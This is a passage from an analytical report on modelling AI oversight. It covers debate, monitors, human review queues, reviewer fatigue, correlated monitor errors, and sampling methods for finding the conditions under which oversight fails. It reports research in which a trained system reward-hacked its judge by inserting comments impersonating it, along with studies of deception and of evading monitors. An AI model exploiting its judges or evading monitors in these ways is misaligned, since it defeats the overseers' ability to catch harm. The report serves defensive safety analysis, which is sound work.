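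The figures are also extrapolations. The 14 systems had general scores from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so no pair was 400 points apart. To reach 400, the researchers extended their fitted lines and assumed that neither role hits a plateau. The strongest system they tested was a version of GPT-4o, which newer systems have long since surpassed. An analyst could reuse the form of the model but would have to measure the slopes again.

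Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent. The researchers tested only single steps, and note that dependencies between steps could make errors compound or shrink. Errors seem more likely to compound if successive systems come from one developer and share training data, because a trick that fools one may fool the next.

They also extend the calculation over time. Suppose a company repeats the whole chain at intervals of τ, each attempt fails with probability f, and any failure is permanent. The chance that the company is still in control after time t is then (1 − f)^(t/τ). If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of failing and a new chain starts every six months, the chance of keeping control drops below one half after about seven years.

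### Which parameters to sample

An analyst using this model would sample the two slopes and the two gaps, but sampling the gaps independently gives a perverse result. If Δ_domain stays fixed, a larger general gap makes nested oversight easier in the model, because it implies systems near the first overseer's level are worse at evading it. A search could then find that the scheme fails when the capability gap is small.

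It is safer to sample the head start b, which is the overseer's lead in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and to calculate Δ_domain from it as m_H × Δ_general − b. For the coding agent, which has a single monitor, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((m_H × Δ_general − b)/400))

With a head start of 200 points and a general gap of 400, the monitor has a 24 percent chance of success if the overseen system's slope is 1, and a 50 percent chance if it is 0.5. The monitor's slope, m_G, does not affect these chances, but it matters when the company upgrades the monitor or adds a second stage.

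The analyst also needs to convert the capability gap to Elo points, because the table of conditions in the previous section gives it as a ratio of time horizons, from 1 to 10. One simple choice is Δ_general = k × log₁₀(ratio), where k is the number of Elo points equivalent to a tenfold difference in time horizon. k would be an assumption, so the analyst should sample it too, perhaps from 100 to 400.

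The researchers instructed the overseen system to misbehave, so the games did not measure how often it would do so unprompted. That rate may depend on the capability gap. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on monitoring deception in negotiations between language models, cites research in which deception intensified as the gap grew. If that is true more widely, cases with a large gap should also tend to have a higher attempt rate.

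### Newer evidence on debate

Debate performed best in the MIT study. Two experiments from 2026 tested it with newer AI systems, and their titles seem to contradict each other.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong AI system propose solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. A critic, played by the same system, then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which the proposer argues its case without a critic. They averaged each judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

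| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

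Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairings to two requirements. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it. Neither held for the gpt-oss judge. Among the transcripts they reviewed in which it reached the correct verdict, it had checked the solution in 67 to 82 percent of those without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent of those with one.

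A model that takes the capability gap as its only input would predict similar results for two of the pairings. Working alone, the larger Qwen debater solved 73.7 percent of the programming problems and its judge 65.2 percent, while the gpt-oss debater solved 67.7 percent and its judge 59.0 percent. The gaps are almost identical, at 8.5 and 8.7 points, yet debate clearly helped one judge and had no measurable effect on the other. With only five pairings, the explanation is still a hypothesis. Both requirements also failed together each time, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough.

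In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied factual beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, and a judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. They collected 507 judgements from people and more than 75,000 from AI systems across all their experiments. They arranged for about half the people to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

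| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Among the AI judges, debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but lowered the small Gemma model's accuracy to roughly chance. Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three.

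All of the larger AI judges were far more accurate than people, even after the debate, although the title makes the AI judges sound worse. The larger judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so debate could add little. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their task was simple and that the gap between the debater and the larger judges was narrow.

### Where the findings conflict

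Some of the conflict comes from differences in study design. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compared the same judge before and after debate. The tasks also differed. A judge can test a program or a puzzle solution by working through it, but can't work out the history of aviation by reasoning alone. The critic in the programming experiment was also free to agree with a correct solution, whereas one debater in the factual debates always had to defend a falsehood.

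Sources disagree about how the capability gap affects debate. In the MIT model, the debaters' ability hardly matters and a better judge always does better. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best at an intermediate gap. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in ability to benefit, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. Human judges don't fit this pattern easily, since their gap was presumably the largest and they still benefited. The biggest gain in the other experiment doesn't fit easily either, because Opus 4.5 was judging its immediate successor, Opus 4.6, which is close to it in general ability. But Opus 4.6 solved 60.5 percent of the logic puzzles and Opus 4.5 only 28.8 percent. The gap on the task may therefore be a better guide to how much debate helps than the gap in general ability, which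 is a reason to keep the two separate, as the MIT model does.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak AI judges on expert-level questions on which two stronger systems had disagreed. Judges were right 49.2 percent of the time after a debate, 57.0 percent after reading independent arguments from each system, and 62.1 percent when the two systems worked together to resolve their disagreement. Debate did relatively better with stronger judges. The paper's theory assumes that a judge's accuracy falls to one half as its ability falls to zero, an assumption the Elo formula does not make. The collaborative method is a poor fit for a control protocol because it relies on the stronger systems being honest.

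The evidence on people is mixed too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy. AI judges with assigned personas did better still. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simpler forms of help in *Confirmation bias* and found no overall benefit, although seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong. They also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic study and concluded that its participants had probably benefited from knowing things the AI did not. That advantage shrinks as AI systems improve, so an analyst shouldn't assume that people's gains from debate will last.

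All of these experiments tested judges against systems that had not been trained to beat them. By contrast, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained an AI system on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the system learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting comments that impersonated it. About 90 percent of answers contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge itself was kept fixed, but its verdicts became less and less reliable.

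Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The system's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one, compared with 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded it for answers they knew to be correct. But this worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. They also found that a rebuttal round helped when they weakened the judge further, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not change judges' verdicts.

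If the overseen system learns from the overseer's verdicts, the overseer's success can decline even while the capability gap stays constant. So if a company trains its coding agent on the monitor's decisions, the amount of that training belongs in the list of conditions.

### Running rival models side by side

An analyst could average these findings into a single curve, but that curve would describe none of the experiments. Deep uncertainty includes disagreement about the right model, so it makes more sense to run several. For a scheme that uses debate, the candidates might be:

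| Model | Rule | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ability | Success rises with the judge's general ability, and the debaters' ability has no effect | *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* |
| Useful critic | Debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims | Elasky and colleagues |
| Middle range | Debate helps at moderate gaps and does harm at small and large ones | Carro and colleagues |
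| Fall to chance | Success drops towards 50 percent as the judge gets weaker | Jiang and colleagues |

The choice of model then becomes one more condition, with four possible values. In an invented example, an unaided judge is right 70 percent of the time, the scheme fails if accuracy is below 75 percent, and the capability gap is 500 points. The critic is better than the judge, and the judge checks its claims. Under the useful-critic model, debate might add 10 percentage points, so the case passes with 80 percent. Under the middle-range model, a gap of 500 might be too large, so that debate subtracts 10 percentage points and the case fails with 60 percent. The two cases match on every other condition but get opposite labels. A search could not explain the difference without data on which model produced each case.

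Established tools can handle a categorical condition such as which of several rival models of debate is correct. In *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain that PRIM, the trimming algorithm, cuts thin slices from the top or bottom of a numerical range but removes a category whole. Their example has 110 runs, of which 30 are of interest. Under the simplest scoring rule, PRIM drops an entire category and loses 5 of those 30 runs. Under a rule that divides the improvement by the amount of data removed, it cuts a thin slice of the numerical input instead. With only four models of debate, dropping one would remove about a quarter of the runs, so an analyst should use the second rule. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested that rule on published case studies from other fields, and using it to choose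 between models of debate is an adaptation.

The analyst can run each model equally often, but this doesn't make them equally likely. If the scheme fails over the same ranges under all four models, the company can act without waiting for researchers to settle the dispute. If it fails only under the middle-range model, the company should test whether that model describes its own judge. It can give the judge a few hundred solutions that the company already knows to be correct or incorrect, with and without a critic, and repeat the test with stronger and weaker debaters. Elasky and colleagues recommend a similar check before deployment to find out whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

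## Modelling monitors, human reviewers and their shared errors

The Elo formula gives an overseer a single win probability, but a monitor can fail in two ways. It can miss a harmful action, or flag so many harmless ones that nobody has time to read the flags. The model therefore needs a detection rate for harmful actions and a false-flag rate for harmless ones.

### Moving the alarm threshold

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and flag those that score above an alarm threshold, which is separate from the scheme's failure threshold. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-flag rate.

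Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a monitor in everyday use. In the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a classifier blocks risky actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. A quick filter, set to block when in doubt, runs first, and a slower check then reviews whatever the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed (real sessions) | Data thefts missed (synthetic) |
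|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removed about 95 percent of the false flags, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate in real sessions comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 percent. An analyst with only the synthetic tests would have set the detection rate at 94 percent, compared with 83 percent in real sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the synthetic tests covered only data theft, but the gap is a reason to sample detection rates well below what synthetic tests suggest.

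### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with a 90 percent detection rate flags 90 of the harmful ones. With a false-flag rate of 1 percent, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real, or about 0.9 percent. In general, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, then

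share of flags that are real = h × d / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

The table shows the same million actions at three alarm thresholds, with invented rates.

| Alarm threshold | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 98 | 99,990 | 0.1% |

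When harm is this rare, better detection hardly changes the share of flags that are real. With perfect detection and a 1 percent false-flag rate, 99 percent of flags would still be false. Cutting the false-flag rate to 0.1 percent while keeping detection at 90 percent would raise the real share to 8.3 percent.

The table of conditions lists an attempt rate per run, which the analyst has to convert to a rate per action, h. If one run in 100 contains a single harmful action, and each run has 100 actions, then h is 1 in 10,000, as in this example. h can be far lower. Anthropic's search for security incidents produced about 2.3 million flags for every real incident.

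### Review as a queue

People can read only some of the flags. Let c stand for review capacity and v for the volume of flags, both as shares of all actions, and let a stand for reviewer accuracy. Then

share of harmful actions caught = d × a × min(1, c / v)

The last term is 1 when reviewers can read every flag, and otherwise it is the share they can read. Because v grows with the false-flag rate, a more sensitive monitor can make the scheme worse. If reviewers read 1,000 flags at random, they see about 57 harmful actions at the high alarm threshold above, 9 at the middle one and 1 at the low one.

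The formula is simple enough to check by hand because it leaves a lot out:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every action reaches the monitor | Multiply the result by the monitored share |
| Reviewers pick flags at random | If the monitor ranks flags well, reviewers catch more than the formula predicts |
| Flags arrive at a steady rate | Reviewers fall behind on busy days and have time to spare on quiet ones, so they catch less |
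| Nobody returns to an unread flag | Reviewers who work through a backlog catch more, but later |
| Reviewers look only at flagged actions | Random checks of unflagged actions catch some of what the monitor missed |
| Reviewer accuracy does not depend on workload | Tired reviewers catch less |

When flags arrive unevenly, some can go unread even if reviewers have enough capacity on average. Suppose reviewers can read 100 flags a day, and the monitor raises 50 on half the days and 150 on the other half. The average is 100, so the formula gives a read rate of 100 percent. If unread flags expire overnight, reviewers read only 150 of every 200, or 75 percent.

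A backlog matters most when the claim has a deadline, such as finding harmful actions within 24 hours. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks at that rate, though they concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. The response can be slow even when review starts promptly. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. For harms that build up quickly, the model needs to include the time reviewers take to respond as well as the time they take to read.

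### Filters between the monitor and the reviewer

At large AI developers, people review only some of the flags that monitors raise. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. AI systems filter and summarise these flags, and people then review about 50 of the transcripts, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most 0.0001 percent of all transcripts. The table of conditions gives a range of 0.5 to 10 percent for review capacity, which suits a company whose engineers read the monitor's flags themselves. For a developer like Anthropic, the lower limit would have to be thousands of times smaller.

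If the 50 transcripts were a random draw, reviewers would see 1 in 2,000 of the real flags. The filters presumably do much better, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees had independently reported, which reveals little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

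For these companies, the formula must therefore also include the share of real flags that survive filtering. Without published evidence, the analyst has to give this factor a wide range. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Those figures would supply almost every term in the formula except review capacity and flag volume.

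### Tired and trusting reviewers

Reviewer accuracy had the weakest support in the table of conditions, with an assumed range of 50 to 95 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests it can be much lower. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

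These testers probably did worse than a company's own engineers would. They weren't working on their own code, and they saw every request for approval, whereas a reviewer reading a queue knows that a monitor flagged each item as suspicious. Anthropic also published the study to justify making its classifier the default. Still, an analyst should extend the range for reviewer accuracy down to about 5 percent.

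In ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 62 percent have at some point switched prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. This may reflect trust in the agent or impatience, and we can't tell which from behaviour alone. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to occasional substantial decisions than to frequent small ones. However, they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

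To include fatigue, the analyst can make reviewer accuracy depend on how many items each person reads. Suppose a reviewer catches 17 percent of the harmful items among the first 50 read and 5 percent after that. One person reading 100 items then catches 11 percent of the harmful ones, while two people splitting the same 100 items evenly catch 17 percent. False flags therefore do harm both by crowding real flags out of the queue and by tiring the reviewers.

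The planted actions suggested earlier for measuring reviewer accuracy would also reveal fatigue. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport security already uses a similar test, projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds to see how often screeners notice them. They caution that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

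### Oversight demand and capacity

The volume of work and the supply of reviewers often change together. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines how oversight changes as AI systems take over AI research. It defines oversight demand as the amount of oversight a process needs, and oversight capacity as the ability to provide it, which includes expertise and tools as well as labour. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. A company with enough capacity can still have an oversight gap if it assigns its qualified people to other work.

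Automation could narrow or widen the oversight gap. It frees researchers from routine work, leaves detailed logs that people can audit, and may produce better monitoring tools. More capable systems may also make fewer errors. But AI systems produce more code and experiments per hour than people do, and a company that automates its research may employ fewer people who could check them. The remaining staff may lose the hands-on knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers could use the time saved to make AI more capable, which would further increase the demand for oversight.

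In the model, review capacity (c) and flag volume (v) should not vary independently. If automation doubles the agent's output and halves the number of reviewers, the ratio c / v falls to a quarter of its old value. An analyst who samples the two separately will include cases in which output rises sharply but reviewers can still check the same share of it. Adding a single condition for the level of automation that influences both keeps such cases from dominating the sample.

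Several of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would provide inputs for the model. Controlled experiments with an AI system told to subvert the research process would measure how well subversion is detected. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time would show how many hours go to review. Checking a random sample of AI-written work for defects, and grouping the results by how much review the work had received, would show how well that review works. Chan and colleagues rate the defect checks as low to moderate in feasibility, partly because people and AI systems often write work together.

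### When two monitors miss the same thing

A company that is worried about misses might add a second monitor. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors miss the same actions. Suppose each misses a share m of harmful actions. Record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each monitor's record then has a variance of m(1 − m), and the correlation r between the two records is their covariance divided by that variance. The covariance is the share both monitors miss, minus m². Rearranging gives

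share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10 percent, the two together miss 1 percent when r is 0, 5.5 percent when r is 0.5, and 10 percent when r is 1, the same as one monitor alone.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for AI judges. Nine models from seven families answered three sets of 1,000 questions about what a short text implies, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 on the three sets. At those values, two monitors that each miss 10 percent of cases would both miss the same 4.0 to 4.5 percent, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent.

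Adding more judges soon adds little if they tend to make the same errors. A panel of k judges with correlation r is worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2. At that correlation, a panel of any size is worth at most 1 / r, or about 2.6 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for judges with equal accuracy and equal positive correlation. On one of Kohli's question sets, all nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent.

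People often disagree on these questions, and the judges got about a third of them wrong on the set with the highest correlation. The correlations between pairs of judges on that set ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Monitors looking for stolen passwords face a different task, so their errors could be more or less correlated, but this is a reasonable first range for r until the company measures its own monitors.

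The correlation also depends on which models a company combines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models that share a developer or architecture more often give the same wrong answer, as do more accurate models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. If this continues, each new generation of monitors may miss less on its own, but adding a second monitor may provide less extra protection.

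A monitor can also share errors with the agent it oversees. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41 percent. When the agent and monitor are built from the same model, the simulation may therefore need to give the monitor a lower detection rate than its general ability suggests.

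Human reviewers don't always catch what a monitor misses, even though we would expect them to make different mistakes from AI systems. In Anthropic's study, testers missed 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 116, and both missed 110. If the misses had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. The correlation between the misses is only 0.09, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because the correlation can't exceed 0.14 when the two miss rates are this unequal. The testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them to the classifier would have raised detection by about half a percentage point.

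### Shared causes of failure

A correlation describes how often monitors fail together, but not why. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) look for the reasons, starting from defence in depth, the practice of stacking several protections so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. If the same circumstances defeat all ten, they fail together 10 percent of the time.

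Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training a strong system on a weaker one's labels share almost all their failure conditions. The last two of these have identical entries in the paper's summary table. All three could fail, for example, if an AI system learns early to fake good behaviour, or if judging a task is no easier than doing it. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system generalises dangerously from its safety training.

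The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, their table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They exclude monitoring, so their results don't give a value of r for two monitors. But their approach suggests a better way to model shared failures than sampling r directly.

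The analyst can name a shared cause of errors and treat it as a condition. Suppose 5 percent of harmful actions involve something neither monitor can see, such as a tool that writes no logs, so both monitors miss them all. If each monitor misses 10 percent of harmful actions overall, it must miss about 5.3 percent of the rest. If those other misses are independent, about 5.3 percent of all harmful actions get past both monitors, which corresponds to an r of about 0.47. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot can't reduce the share that all of them miss below 5 percent.

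Scenario discovery can only find conditions that are in the model, so it matters whether the model includes the causes of shared errors or only their correlation, r. The company can see what to fix from a failure region defined by "more than 5 percent of actions go unlogged", but has little to work with if the region is defined by "r above 0.4". Modelling a shared cause also determines how often three or more monitors fail together, which a pairwise correlation does not.

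### Reliability without capability

The previous section linked an overseer's success to its general ability, but Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a task on which this link was weak or absent. Xu uses "oversight gap" to mean how far a monitor falls short of the best result possible with its evidence. Chan and colleagues use the phrase differently.

In Xu's tests, an assistant tells a customer something from the customer's own records, such as a delivery address. In half the transcripts, the value has leaked from another customer's records. The monitor sees one transcript and decides whether to block it. Xu scored monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean transcripts left alone. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and no monitor can score more than

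1/2 + TV / 2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different clean and leaky transcripts are, from 0 when they look identical to 1 when they never overlap. Xu could set TV exactly by controlling how often the leaked value had the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address.

When every leak was of the wrong type, a 20-line program caught them all with no false alarms. Nine AI models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9 percent, and the best reached about 70. Their scores showed no detectable relationship with capability (a rank correlation of 0.15). Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the value was of the right kind. Among the seven models tested with both prompts, the average rose from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, closing 61 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

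Other leaks were impossible to recognise from one transcript. The monitor still performed at chance when told to imagine how a second run would have gone. Giving it a real second run, with only the other customer's data changed, raised the average to 65.8 percent, and adding a rule for comparing the two runs raised it to 90.0 percent.

Monitors with similar accuracy can also create very different workloads for reviewers. On undecidable cases, where the right response was to say so, one small Llama model approved 98 percent of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81 percent of the clean transcripts. Both kinds of monitor score about 50 percent, but the first would leave reviewers with almost nothing to read and the second would overload them.

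Xu also reports that two leading AI models missed the same flaw in an earlier version of the test, approving all 40 of its topics. A simple statistical check then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Correcting this invalidated three of the findings.

Capability may still matter despite the study's results. Nine models are enough to reveal only a large effect, all of them are well behind those of late 2026, and better models may need less prompting. Capability could also explain some of the gap that remained after the extra sentence. But the results are good grounds for treating the monitor's evidence and instructions as conditions separate from capability. An analyst could set the detection rate from the capability gap when the monitor has a suitable rule and the records it needs,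 and much lower when either is missing.

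## Sampling the conditions and finding the failure regions

An analyst with a working model has to choose which combinations of values to run, because running all of them is rarely practical. The table of conditions for the coding agent has eight rows, so testing just five values of each would take 5⁸, or 390,625, runs. At one minute per run, that is about nine months of computing. Much of that computing would also be wasted. If only two of the eight conditions mattered, the grid would test just 25 combinations of those two, 15,625 times each.

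### Latin hypercube sampling

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a much smaller number of cases evenly over the range of every condition. It comes from a 1979 paper on computer models of nuclear reactor safety, reprinted as McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*. To draw N cases, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Divide the range of each condition into N slices of equal probability.
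2. Draw one value at random from each slice.
3. Shuffle the values of each condition and combine them into N cases.

Here is a sample of four cases, with a detection rate between 20 and 100 percent and a false-flag rate between 0 and 8 percent:

| Case | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 34% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 71% | 5.2% |

The sample contains exactly one value from each quarter of each range. If only the false-flag rate matters, the analyst has still tested four values of it, whereas a two-by-two grid would have tested only two, so the analyst doesn't have to know in advance which conditions are important.

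McKay and colleagues tested Latin hypercube sampling on a model of the pressure in a water-filled pipe after it bursts. The model had four uncertain inputs. They ran it 16 times with each sampling method and repeated this 50 times. Estimates of the average pressure varied about a quarter as much with Latin hypercube sampling as with random sampling. They also proved that Latin hypercube sampling is at least as precise as random sampling if the result always moves in one direction as each input rises. Some oversight models don't meet this condition. In the middle-range model of debate, for example, a growing capability gap first helps and then harms. An analyst can still use the method on such models, but it may be less precise than random sampling.

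### Uniform draws

Analysts usually give every value in a condition's range the same chance of selection. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov and Böhm, 2019) describes this as normal practice under deep uncertainty. Analysts sample uniformly to cover every part of the range, not because they believe all the values are equally likely.

The analyst still has to choose a scale. The attempt rate in the table of conditions runs from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5. On an ordinary scale, 99.5 percent of uniform draws would be above 1 in 1,000, and the sample would contain almost no well-behaved agents. On a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten the same weight, about 32 percent would be above 1 in 1,000. A logarithmic scale is better for any condition whose range covers several factors of ten. The scale affects how many cases land in each part of the range, and therefore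 the share of cases that fail, so the analyst should report the scale with the results.

Standard Latin hypercube sampling also treats the conditions as independent. When conditions vary together, the analyst should instead sample their shared cause, such as the level of automation from the previous section.

### How many cases to run

The number of cases depends mostly on the smallest failure region that the analyst wants to be able to find. If a region fills a share p of the sampled space, one random case misses it with probability 1 − p, and n cases all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, the analyst needs

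n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a region that fills 1 percent of the space, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 cases. The number grows quickly when a failure depends on several conditions at once. The table covers the case where each of these conditions has to fall within a particular quarter of its range.

| Conditions in the combination | Share of the space | Cases for a 95% chance of one hit | Cases for an average of 20 hits |
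|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11 | 80 |
| 2 | 6.25% | 47 | 320 |
| 3 | 1.56% | 191 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 0.39% | 766 | 5,120 |

The last column matters because one hit shows that failures exist but is almost no help in locating the region's boundaries. Arzamasov and Böhm stop their search once a region is down to 20 cases, so 20 is a reasonable minimum to plan for.

These figures are for random sampling. Latin hypercube sampling covers a single condition better, since eight cases are certain to include one in any given quarter of its range. But it doesn't ensure that any particular combination of conditions is sampled, so the random figures are a reasonable guide for the lower rows.

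Published studies vary widely in the number of cases they use. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, mentions databases with hundreds to millions of combinations. RAND's study of the California water plan used 200 cases. With 200 random cases, any region smaller than about 1.5 percent of the space has more than a 5 percent chance of being missed. When the model is a short formula, such as the one for the share of harmful actions caught, 100,000 cases take seconds, so there is little reason to run fewer.

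### When the same case can pass or fail

A model that includes chance can give different results for the same inputs. For example, the reviewers may happen to pick the harmful flags from the queue in one run but not in the next.

Suppose a scheme fails if it misses more than 10 percent of harmful actions. A case in which it would miss 8 percent in the long run should pass. But if each run contains only 20 harmful actions, the scheme will miss 3 or more in about 21 percent of runs, and the analyst will record a failure. Averaging ten runs reduces the chance of a wrong label to about 12 percent, and averaging 50 reduces it to about 1 percent.

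Wrong labels blur the edge of a failure region. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes the edge in such models as a zone where successes and failures mix. When Arzamasov and Böhm flipped some labels in a simulation of an electricity grid, the regions they found got worse as the share of flipped labels rose.

An analyst can run every case once, see where the results are mixed, and repeat only the cases in those areas. Repeating every case 50 times would be wasteful, because most are far from the boundary between success and failure and would get the same label each time. The analyst can also record the share of runs that failed instead of a yes-or-no label, because PRIM can search for regions where a numerical result is high.

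### When each case is a live test

Some companies will want to test the scheme itself instead of a model of it. In a live test, a real agent does real work with harmful actions planted in it, and the monitor and engineers respond. If each case took two hours of the engineers' time, the 766 cases in the table would take 1,532 hours, or about nine months of full-time work for one person. Running each case ten times would take more than seven years.

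Live tests also give the analyst less control over the conditions. A company can choose how many hours its engineers spend on review, but it can't set the capability gap to exactly 3.7, because it has to pick pairs of existing AI systems and accept the gaps between them. If it has only four suitable pairs, the analyst can't tell where between two neighbouring gaps the scheme begins to fail.

It is cheaper to measure the model's inputs with live tests, such as the detection rate at each of the four gaps, and do the sampling in simulation. If the company doesn't trust any simulation of its scheme, it can reduce the number of live tests with a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that stands in for the tests. The last part of this section describes how surrogate models work.

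### Coverage, density and interpretability

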